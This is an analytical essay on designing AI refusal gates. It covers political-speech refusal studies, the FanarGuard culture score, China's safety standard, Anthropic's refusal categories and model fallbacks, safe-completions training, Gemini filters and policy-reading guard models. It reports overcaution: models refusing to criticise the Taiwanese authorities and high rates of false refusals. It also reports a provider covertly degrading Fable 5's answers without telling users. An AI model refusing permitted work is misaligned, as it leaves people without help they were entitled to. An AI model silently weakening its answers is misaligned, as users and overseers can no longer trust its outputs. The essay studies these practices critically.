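Taiwan is the most informative case because its law can't explain the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. The Gemini and DeepSeek labels seem to be swapped in the Board's table. The row marked Gemini 3 Flash contains refusals, although the Board reports in its text that this model refused none. With the labels swapped back, the table matches the overall rates in the text, and DeepSeek-V3's refusal rate is 25% for Taiwan and 2.6% for the other four.

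Training data could produce such a pattern without anyone intending it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in a public training collection. After the researchers further trained an older Llama model on 6,400 state-scripted news items, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. They also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, whereas the Board asked only in English, as the Associated Press pointed out in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). The *Nature* study shows that training data can have this effect, but not how much of the Board's gap the effect explains.

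Meta, which funds the Board but had no role in the test, declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. The Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, spoke of "censorship by proxy that goes across borders", according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026). Suzor, also a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. Outside the Board, Calvert (2026) defends the study's importance in *Chilling Political Dissent*. He contrasts its data with the US Federal Trade Commission's worry that AI companies secretly distort answers for ideological reasons, which he considers speculative.

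A gate with a separate legality output would make some of these explanations testable. A tester could send the same flyer request twice, with the user's country set to Australia and then to Thailand. If the gate worked as intended, the legality output would change and the request would go through in Australia. If the gate refused in both places and the danger score was high, the tester would know to examine the danger estimate. But if the model had learned to refuse, the gate could flag nothing and the user would still get no flyer. The records would then at least rule out the legality table as the cause.

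### A score for custom

Custom is harder to look up than law because no legislature publishes it. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) tried to teach it to a guard model from examples. Their model, built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, reads a prompt and its answer and gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for safety and one for how well the answer fits norms widely recognized in Arab societies. For example, if a user asks whether it is OK to eat frog meat, a reply that calls it safe and a delicacy is harmless but conflicts with dietary norms in many of those societies.

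The researchers started from conversations in which users of Fanar, an Arabic chatbot, had flagged answers as culturally wrong. They sorted these into topics and had language models write new prompts, along with answers that followed or broke cultural norms. They then added publicly available safety data and translated everything into Arabic. The resulting dataset has more than 468,000 prompt-and-answer pairs. A panel of language models rated safety and culture separately. The safety label is the panel's average rating, but the culture label is its lowest, so one low rating is enough to mark an answer down on culture.

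To check the culture score, three people rated 1,448 answers to 1,008 sensitive questions. The table compares their ratings with those from FanarGuard's 4-billion-parameter version and from four general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. It reports agreement as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect.

| Rater | Average error, in points | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, against each other | 0.80 | 0.64 |
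| FanarGuard | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Four general-purpose models, on average | 0.91 | 0.38 |

FanarGuard's average error is about the same as a person's, but the comparison slightly favors FanarGuard. Fatehkia and his co-authors compared each person with the average of the other two, and FanarGuard with the average of all three, which varies less. An error of 0.79 points is also large on a five-point scale. If a deployer refused every answer scoring below 3, both FanarGuard and a human reviewer would misjudge many borderline answers.

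Predicting a second score does not seem to have made FanarGuard's safety score poor. On five public safety tests, its average F1 was 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic, while WildGuard's fell from 0.86 in English to 0.57 in Arabic. Much of FanarGuard's advantage in Arabic probably comes from training on Arabic text. Testing whether predicting both scores reduces accuracy would require a version of FanarGuard that predicts only the safety score.

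With separate scores for safety and culture, a deployer can set a threshold for each. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which describes the platform that now uses FanarGuard, gives examples of answers that FanarGuard rates safe but culturally misaligned. One is a recipe for Caribbean rum cake, and another calls consensual sex before marriage a personal choice. A cooking site in Sydney could ignore the culture score and publish the cake recipe, but still block instructions for a fake antivirus program that steals data. A religious school in Doha could refuse to give the recipe without refusing more questions about medicine or chemistry.

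The separation is incomplete, though. In another example, a user requests a song in the style of the Quran, and FanarGuard rates the answer both unsafe and culturally misaligned. Such a song would offend many believers, but it would not give anyone the means to hurt people. The cooking site would refuse the request even with the culture score switched off, because the safety score also reflects a norm.

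The culture score also combines several grounds. Its test questions cover family life, gender roles, legal norms, political sensitivity and blasphemy. A newspaper in Beirut that wanted to avoid blasphemy but welcomed political argument couldn't do both with one threshold. It couldn't adjust for Lebanon either, since the researchers deliberately left out differences among Arabic-speaking communities.

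### One exam for danger and state norms

China's national standard for generative AI uses the same test for danger and for violations of state norms. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 safety risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image and promoting terrorism. One of the eight covers violence, obscenity and pornography together. Nine more are kinds of discrimination. The rest concern business, other people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services.

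The standard's reference assessment methods call for two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The 5% ceiling on refusals is a good idea because it stops a service from passing by refusing everything. The bank of questions to answer must include questions about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, so a model has to talk about politics. But a separate test requires at least 90% of its sampled output to be free of all 31 risks.

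The standard's weakness is that it sets a single pass mark for all the risks together. A model that faces 300 questions it should refuse can wrongly answer 15 of them and still pass. The standard requires at least 20 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. In a bank of 500, a risk with only 20 questions would supply about 12 of the 300. A model could answer all 12 and still pass, even if they were about terrorism rather than the national image. The refusal bank must cover discrimination by occupation, but it doesn't have to cover endangering someone's physical or mental health, because that risk is in a different group.

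Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are. The standard grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. In its introduction to that document, the center notes that some of the risks are widely recognized internationally, while others are specific to China's censored internet. A foreign deployer who adopts a Chinese guard model might want to screen for only the first kind. Alibaba Cloud, Ant and DeepSeek all helped draft the standard, which may be why Ant's SingGuard has a category for advocating fundamental political change. If a guard model returns one verdict for the whole list of risks, the deployer has to enforce the state's norms to get the protection from terrorism.

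### Whether a separate output helps the censor

Giving law and custom their own outputs carries a political risk. A government that wants chatbots to refuse to criticize it has to have someone write a filter or retrain a model. But if a company already sells a gate with a legality table and a score for local custom, the government can ask for another row in the table or a stricter threshold. FanarGuard's culture score already covers political sensitivity, so part of the technical work is done.

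Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates may come with content restrictions. A person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

The reply is that governments can already censor without a system that separates harm from norms. China's standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, which is crude but effective. The Board's results also suggest that limits on political speech can reach users abroad even when nobody has announced a rule. If a company enforces Thai law through a separate output, it can apply the restriction only in Thailand, and an auditor can count how often it caused a refusal. Training the same rule into the model applies it in every country and doesn't give the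 auditor that count.

But the count is useful to the public only if the company publishes it. OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that whenever ChatGPT omits content for legal reasons, the response will indicate the type of information omitted and the rationale. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* likewise relays that users of the global version in the UAE would get a notice instead of a silent refusal. OpenAI also says that localization can't change the substance or balance of facts, which would be hard to reconcile with a monarchy's political line. However, these promises are for products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. Its bans on enabling violence, persecution and mass surveillance apply to every deployment, but a local version that a partner operates might not have to tell users what is missing.

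Outsiders have little chance of finding this out. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, describes how the Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, asking whether they had sought user data from AI companies or tried to influence models' output. None supplied the information. Most said they held no such information or had no relevant policy, while London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding some of it. None of the five countries was among the restrictive ones in the Board's test, so even full answers would have revealed little about the Thai flyer. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive, but the Board found almost nothing about the substance of their dealings with governments.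 It wants companies to disclose government requests that affect output and to tell users when a refusal is based on a law.

The case for a separate output is stronger for law than for custom. An entry in a legality table can name a statute and a country, so a lawyer can check the company's reading of the statute, and the company can delete the entry after a repeal. A custom score has no text to check, and a government can call any criticism of itself a breach of local custom. A designer can reduce this risk by requiring a statute for every legal entry, applying each entry only in the country that passed the statute, and keeping criticism of governments out of the custom score. An official who wanted the flyer blocked would then have to cite a law, and the activist in Sydney would still get her flyer.

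## What happens after a request is flagged

Labeling requests as dangerous, illegal, or offensive makes a practical difference when the gate can respond in several ways. It can refuse, answer in part, add a warning, pass the request to a less capable model, ask for proof of identity, or answer and keep a record. If every label led to the same refusal, the labels would improve the gate's records but change little for the person asking.

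### Which action suits which request

| Request | Actions that could work | An action that wouldn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Growing a pathogen | Give only general information; use a weaker model; ask for proof of a suitable laboratory | A warning, because the people at risk would never see it |
| Crude ethnic joke for a script | Add a warning; offer a milder joke | A weaker model, which could write the same joke |
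| Flyer against the king of Thailand | Refuse in Thailand; elsewhere, answer and mention the risk of taking it there | A weaker model, whose flyer would be just as illegal |
| Erotica for adults | Check the user's age | Proof that the user works for a reputable institution |
| Printing hidden reasoning | Refuse and offer a summary | A warning, because the reader is the person taking the text |

Sending the pathogen request to a weaker model reduces the risk because much of the danger lies in what a stronger model could add, such as working out why an experiment failed. Whether a response is offensive or illegal doesn't depend on the model's ability in that way. A gate that labeled requests only as "unsafe" would give the system no basis for deciding when to fall back to a weaker model.

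Answering a request and keeping a record of it makes sense when the request reveals little on its own. One question about growing microbes is probably homework, but a single account might ask forty, each about a different step of a dangerous procedure. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms. Every user loses some privacy as a result, including those whose requests no classifier flags.

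### A refusal in Anthropic's API

Developers' programs send requests to a model through an interface called an API. By November 2026, six Claude models had classifiers that could refuse these requests. When a classifier refuses one, the program receives a response with the web's standard code for success, no answer, and a field giving "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. A second field gives the category, and a third gives a one-sentence explanation for people to read. Anthropic warns developers that this sentence may change, so their programs should use the first field to detect a refusal.

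| Category | What the request could do, according to Anthropic | Charge if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| "bio" | Enable biological harm, such as through dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| "frontier_llm" | Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| "general_harms" | Break another part of the usage policy | No |
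| null | Matches no named category | No |

Null is a permanent value that Anthropic does not intend to replace. A developer who gets it knows that a classifier stopped the request but not why.

The codes also cover only the classifier's refusals, one of three kinds that Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes. Requests that fail validation, including a copyright check, produce an ordinary error code. The model's own refusals arrive as normal text, with no category. A company that counts only errors will miss both the classifier's refusals and the model's.

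Fallback to another model is off by default in the API, but a developer can name up to three substitutes or let Anthropic choose one based on the category of the refusal. The "reasoning_extraction" category has no recommended substitute, so requests refused under it stay refused.

In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests switch to another model by default, and users see a notice and the name of the model that answered. If they turn switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests to Fable 5 currently go to Opus 5, but those about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Anthropic thinks Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that make biology dangerous, so it needs no biology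 fallback. Opus 5 is capable enough at hacking, however, that its own riskier cyber requests fall back to Opus 4.8. If both kinds of request had received the same "unsafe" verdict, Anthropic would have had to send them all to Opus 4.8, and biology students would have got an older model unnecessarily.

### What a fallback costs the user

Results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, give some idea of how much a fallback helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, scored 88%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and 20.9% of its attempts triggered a refusal and finished on Opus 4.8. If those attempts had scored zero, Fable 5 could have reached 79.1% at most. The fallback therefore added at least five points, though Fable 5 still scored lower than Mythos 5.

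A fifth of attempts is a lot for a standard coding test. It is also far above the rate at launch, when Anthropic said Fable's safeguards were triggering in under 5% of sessions. Tests concentrate on hard technical work, which a casual user may never bring up. Outside testers found that averages across all subjects hide this difference.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Those figures date from around the launch, before Anthropic narrowed its biology rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

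A fallback can also outlast the request that caused it. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the API keeps the substitution in place for about an hour. Because the classifiers check everything the model reads, a web page or an attached file can trigger one, and the user may then get weaker answers to harmless follow-up questions.

Billing also varies by category. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it says it chose the categories where it measures few false positives. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused prompt of 412 tokens costs less than half a cent, but a million of them cost about $4,100. An honest developer whose program sends 500,000 tokens of documents with each request would pay $5 for each billed refusal.

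"Few false positives" can mean a low volume, as in the developer guide, or a low rate, as in the help pages, which refer to the lowest rates. A classifier that refused 100 requests a day, 40 of them wrongly, would make a low volume of mistakes at a high rate. Anthropic's August announcement described a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, and Anthropic deliberately included dual-use virology research in that scope. Refusing a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about growing a virus may therefore count as correct, and the researcher may have to pay for the refused request.

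### When the rule protects the provider

The "frontier_llm" category uses the system that screens for weapons to enforce a contract rule. Anthropic describes the category as covering help with competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. The classifier, refusal and charge work as they do for "bio", so without the category code, a developer couldn't tell whether Anthropic considered a request a biological threat or a breach of contract.

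The code doesn't settle the reason for the restriction, though. In the system card, Anthropic also cites safety, saying that faster progress at other AI developers could produce systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Elsewhere in the card, it calls the first version of these measures "competitive use safeguards". Giving a rival written permission to use Claude for this work would remove the contractual objection but not the safety one.

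Anthropic's terms forbid using any Claude model to build a competitor, yet a flagged request to Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 can go to a weaker Claude model, and Opus 5 has no classifier to flag such requests. This suggests that the aim is more to withhold the most capable help than to enforce the contract. Anthropic could still have a commercial motive, since a competitor would also want the strongest model most.

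The reasons for "reasoning_extraction" are similarly mixed. Anthropic wants to stop distillation, which means training one model on another's output, and argues that copies of Fable's abilities could spread without its safeguards. Because the rule protects the output itself, an outright block fits better than an answer with a warning.

### Fable 5's hidden interventions

When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, it still answered requests about frontier model development, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answers and didn't tell the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which listed changes to the prompt or the model's internal activity and small amounts of extra training as possible methods. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

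Anthropic disclosed the policy in a paragraph of a 319-page document but concealed each use of it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from AI researchers, policy experts and former Anthropic employees. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "under the table". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the safety reason from the original text, so Anthropic had given it before the criticism.

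Anthropic apologized and reversed the concealment within two days. The system card's changelog for June 11 records that flagged requests would now fall back to an Opus model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. It now called choosing hidden safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category.

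The visible version has a drawback, since Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while refining it. But nobody outside the company could easily check its claim about the hidden version. An engineer who got a poor answer would probably blame the model or her own prompt, and would have no refusal to report. She might also build something on the bad advice, which a plain refusal would have prevented.

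### Limiting the answer instead of refusing

OpenAI's safe-completions approach focuses on controlling what the answer contains. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows why with two prompts that ask for the same figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 answered the technically worded prompt in full and refused the blunter one, although an answer to either would have been equally useful to a bomber. GPT-5 withheld the figures even from the technical version, and instead pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers.

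The training first shows the model examples of three responses: a direct answer, a limited answer, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. In the next stage, the model earns a reward for each answer it produces. One grader scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores compliance with the safety policy from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

These invented scores show how it might work for the question about growing a microbe:

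| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Some practical detail | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| General explanation | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If an answer's safety score is zero, the product is zero however helpful the answer is. The product therefore sets a fixed minimum standard for severe violations, but it is less strict about mild ones. In this example, the answer with some practical detail scores higher than the fully compliant explanation, so the result depends on how harshly the grader marks borderline answers.

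Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and o3 with GPT-5. In the controlled comparison, the model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. In both comparisons, the models trained on safe completions had less severe remaining failures and gave substantially more helpful answers. The helpfulness result calls for some caution because the team averaged helpfulness only over answers graded safe, and the two models in each pair gave safe answers to different sets of prompts.

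This approach doesn't remove the need to separate the grounds for refusal. Each training prompt has a category, such as erotic content, privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with its own written policy, but the reward uses the same safety score for compliance with any of them. A love scene that breaks a rule about taste could therefore get the same zero as a weapon recipe. Partial answers also work better for dangerous requests than for those flagged on other grounds, because danger often rises with detail. A vaguer insult to the Thai king is still an insult, and a polite joke may be no use to a comedian who asked for a crude one.

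The method has not replaced refusals entirely. OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at safely completing unsafe requests, including when the danger came from the wider context. But the standard version of Astra still refuses more advanced hacking tasks, such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal boundary and steers the model toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

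### Asking who wants to know

For the pathogen request, the missing fact may be who is asking. Verified-access programs let a provider relax a restriction for people it has checked. OpenAI requires applicants for its biology program to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on their organization's behalf. Their research purpose must also fit the organization's mission.

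Anthropic runs separate programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and keeping them separate depends on having separate labels. In its launch plan for Fable 5, Anthropic offered selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. Cybersecurity partners got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted.

Verification checks credentials, which are only a rough guide to intentions. An approved scientist could misuse their access or lose control of their account, and an honest amateur may have no institution to vouch for them. Verification programs also take time to reach the people they are meant for. When Anthropic announced wider support for scientists, it said it had enrolled the first participants in a program it was developing with the US government, but that most biology and chemistry researchers would remain limited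 to Opus-class models for now.

Institutional checks would make little sense for the other requests. Proving where he works wouldn't make the comedian's jokes less offensive, and an adult who wants erotica needs to prove only her age. Requiring the activist to identify herself before she gets a flyer could even endanger her if the Thai authorities later obtained the records.

### The case for a plain refusal

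A single refusal message is predictable. A developer can test one response and know what users will see, whereas fallbacks can change the quality, cost and speed of answers partway through a conversation. Having more possible actions also adds ways to fail. For example, a gate that mislabels a dangerous request as a norm violation might add a warning instead of refusing, and so allow the harm. A gate that refuses both kinds of request would still block it despite the wrong label.

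Bad actors can also learn from a detailed code which kind of rule they triggered, which may help them decide what to change. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in its statement about visible safeguards. A provider can limit what an attacker learns by giving the user only a broad category and keeping the precise rule in its internal records. Omitting the code altogether protects less than it might seem to, because an attacker already knows from the refusal that the attempt failed.

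## What deployers can change

A romance publisher and a children's homework app may run on the same model but need opposite rules about love scenes. A provider can let deployers set their own rules either by building filters that each deployer can adjust or by supplying a guard model that reads a policy the deployer has written.

### Adjustable filters over a fixed floor

Google gives developers who use its Gemini models adjustable filters. Google's *Safety settings* lists four that work by subject (harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content) and a newer one for jailbreak attempts. A deployer can set each filter to block content when its probability of being unsafe is high, at least medium, or anything above negligible. The deployer can also turn a filter off, and off is the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google relies on the models' own training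 for most uses.

Some protections apply however deployers set these filters. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that built-in protections always cover. Other fixed filters block child sexual abuse material and answers that would expose data such as national ID numbers.

A comedy site could turn off Gemini's hate speech filter and keep the dangerous content filter at its strictest level. A sample program in Google's *Safety and content filters*, the guide for cloud customers, shows why a deployer might want this control. The program tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. With all four filters at their strictest, the harassment filter gives the answer a probability of 0.72, which counts as medium, and blocks it. The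 dangerous content filter gives it less than 0.00001. The block is a false positive, because Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual and the universe is not an individual. The deployer could avoid it by setting the harassment filter to block only high ratings and leaving the other three unchanged.

The cloud service also returns different codes for different parts of the gate:

| Code | What stopped the answer | Can the deployer adjust it? |
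|---|---|---|
| SAFETY | One of the four subject filters | Yes |
| PROHIBITED_CONTENT | A filter for prohibited material, usually child sexual abuse | No |
| SPII | A filter for sensitive personal data | No |
| RECITATION | A filter for answers that may repeat a source | Not with these settings |

A SAFETY code comes with a list of ratings that marks the category responsible. But *Safety settings* describes a newer interface whose error has only the code "safety" and a message about harmful content. A developer who received this error would know that an adjustable filter had acted, but not which one to adjust.

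Turning off a filter doesn't change what the model itself refuses. When the Oversight Board turned off the cloud filters for its test of political speech, Gemini 3 Pro still refused 30% of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions. To change those refusals, a deployer has to give the model written instructions, and the model might not follow them.

The categories also combine grounds for refusal that a deployer may want to treat differently. Google's harassment filter covers both ridicule and threats, so a comedy site that turns it off to allow ridicule also stops checking for threats. No filter covers insults to a monarch, so a deployer in Bangkok that needed to block the flyer would need another way to do it.

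The filters also fail to weight the probability of harm by its severity, as an estimate of danger should. *Safety settings* warns that the filters it describes consider only probability, so "The robot punched me" may be rated more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", which describes a worse injury. Google's cloud service rates both probability and severity, and by default it blocks an answer if either rating reaches the threshold. Taken literally, that rule would block a history lesson about a massacre, which might rate low on probability but high on severity.

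A deployer that received both scores could do this weighting itself. One of Google's settings, BLOCK_NONE, returns the scores without blocking anything, but the cloud service restricts it to some customers. Any customer can choose OFF, which returns no scores. Google leaves the filters unchanged for a model version it has released but may change them for the next one, so a deployer should retest its thresholds whenever it changes models.

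Deployers can only adjust thresholds for categories that the provider included. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on examples that broke rules from more than 150 real policy documents, and on harmless counterparts. On a scale of 0 to 100, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had an F1 score of 0 on the finance examples, which included fraud and insider trading, and 0.6 on law. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail scored 64.1 on finance and 46.0 on law. A small guard model from IBM scored 90.4 on finance, so the violations were detectable. Azure's main categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which probably explains most of its failure in finance. They don't explain all of its poor results, because it also caught only 11% to 13% of the violations on social media. Changing Azure's thresholds wouldn't help a bank block advice on insider trading.

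### What the published model rules unlock

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should behave, including what deployers may change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the company's rules into hard rules and defaults. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard rules apply regardless of anyone else's instructions. If a user asks the model to roast him, it should generally do so, because his request overrides the default policy against abuse. This matches the waiver test, since the user has agreed to be insulted but the people near the bomb haven't agreed to be put at risk.

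The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order is root, system, developer, user and guideline, and nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. Deployers normally write at the developer level. They can change the model's tone, format and even point of view, but the model should drop defaults such as objectivity only when explicitly told to.

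Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is a long description of the values it wants its model to have. It calls deployers "operators". A guide for engineers, *Claude's New Constitution*, lists what operators can adjust, including tone, the subjects Claude will discuss and explicit content on suitable platforms. Operators cannot change the hard constraints, which cover harms so severe that "no business justification could outweigh them". Fortune (2026) gives the example of meaningful help with a bioweapons attack.

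The romance publisher can therefore ask Claude for love scenes but not for a pathogen, as the waiver test recommends. Other rules that deployers can't change fit that division less neatly. OpenAI's hard rules cover catastrophic risks and direct physical harm, but also breaking the law and undermining the order of authority. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Loneliness can hurt people, but the harm is slower and more disputed than a bomb's, and it falls mainly on the user. Mill would probably have let a competent adult accept that harm, but a company that builds AI companions for adults can't waive the rule for them.

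Concern about liability also shapes the floor. OpenAI names keeping its "license to operate" as one of three goals behind the Model Spec, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), explained this goal as protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI doesn't intend the goals as direct instructions to the model, but wants them to settle ambiguous cases. A crude joke can embarrass OpenAI without hurting anyone, so in a borderline case the model could refuse a merely offensive request to protect the company's reputation. Anthropic has a similar priority. In an article excerpted in University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany observes that the constitution generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators, and credits the company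 with disclosing something so uncomfortable.

Refusal rules also change over time as tastes change. The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that the February 2025 edition considerably loosened the rules on sexual and similar content, although the risk of harm from love scenes had not fallen. OpenAI has revised the document several times since, most recently on October 29, 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

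Providers are entitled to protect themselves, and some legal rules should be fixed because no deployer has the authority to waive them. But a deployer can't tell which fixed rules prevent injuries and which protect the provider unless the provider states the reason for each one. Stating reasons would also make poorly justified rules easier to spot. For its rule on emotional reliance, OpenAI would have to either classify such reliance as a danger and defend that, or let deployers of adult products change the rule.

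### A guard model that reads the deployer's policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard labels each text under a policy that the deployer supplies, instead of a fixed list of categories, and shows its reasoning. The comedy site's policy could allow ethnic jokes in scripts but forbid threats against real people. Google's harassment filter doesn't let deployers make that distinction. Deployers can download the model in two sizes, 120b and 20b, run it on their own computers and choose how much reasoning it does.

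OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which the model received several policies at once. A case counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy.

| Model | Cases with every label right |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
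| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

A score below 50% is less alarming than it sounds because a case counts as correct only if every policy label is right. A model that is right 90% of the time on each policy, with independent errors, gets every label right in 59% of cases with five policies (0.9^5) and 35% with ten (0.9^10). OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, but 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy if there were five and about 93% if there were ten. A wrong label for profanity also fails a case just as a wrong label for weapons does.

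For a gate that only answers or refuses, many of these labeling mistakes would be harmless. If a request breaks the weapons policy, the gate should refuse it even if the model gets the profanity label wrong. A decomposed gate depends more on the individual labels, because a deployer may attach a different action to each. Requiring every label to be correct is therefore a reasonable stress test for that design, though accuracy for each policy would give a deployer more information.

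The 120b model had F1 scores of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and 79.3 on ToxicChat, both public tests. On tests with the same names, Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, scored slightly lower on the first and higher on the second, using the better of its two settings for each. The scores come from different setups, but they don't suggest that giving a guard model a written policy makes it more accurate on ordinary content. The advantage of using a written policy is that the deployer can change it.

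A classifier trained on enough good examples can still outperform the guard model, so OpenAI suggests training one for more complex risks if a company has the time. The guard model's reasoning also takes too much time and computing power to run on everything a large platform handles. OpenAI has the same problem with its internal Safety Reasoner, so it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what the reasoner examines. In some cases, it shows the user an answer while the reasoner is still working and intervenes if the answer turns out to be unsafe. The user doesn't have to wait, but may read unsafe content before OpenAI intervenes.

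A provider should enforce its fixed floor with a separate check that deployers and users can't override with their messages, rather than just writing the floor into the same prompt as the deployer's policy. OpenAI trained the model to put system messages above developer messages, so a company that hosts it can set rules above the deployer's. But in one test, where a system message forbade a certain phrase and a user tried to trick the model into producing it, the 120b model resisted only 81% of the time. Although the test used the model for chat, which OpenAI advises against, a rule against helping with pathogens needs to be more reliable than that.

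### When the rules change

A written policy is useful only if the guard model follows it even when it conflicts with the model's training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) tested this with 265 images, pairing each with seven or eight sets of rules on average. For example, a medical education site might allow a photograph of a naked patient, while a family site would block it.

The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of rule sets that require opposite verdicts on the same image. A model earns credit only if it gets both verdicts right, so one that blocks everything scores 0, and one that guessed at random would score about 25.

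| Model | Average F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained for this task | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model | 59.2 | 3.2 |

GuardReasoner's F1 score was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's, but it almost never changed its verdict correctly when the rules changed. A deployer that looked only at F1 could buy a guard model whose verdicts don't follow the deployer's policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than random guessing, which means it usually gave the same verdict under both sets of rules. The makers of the general-purpose models in the table have since released newer ones, which may do better.

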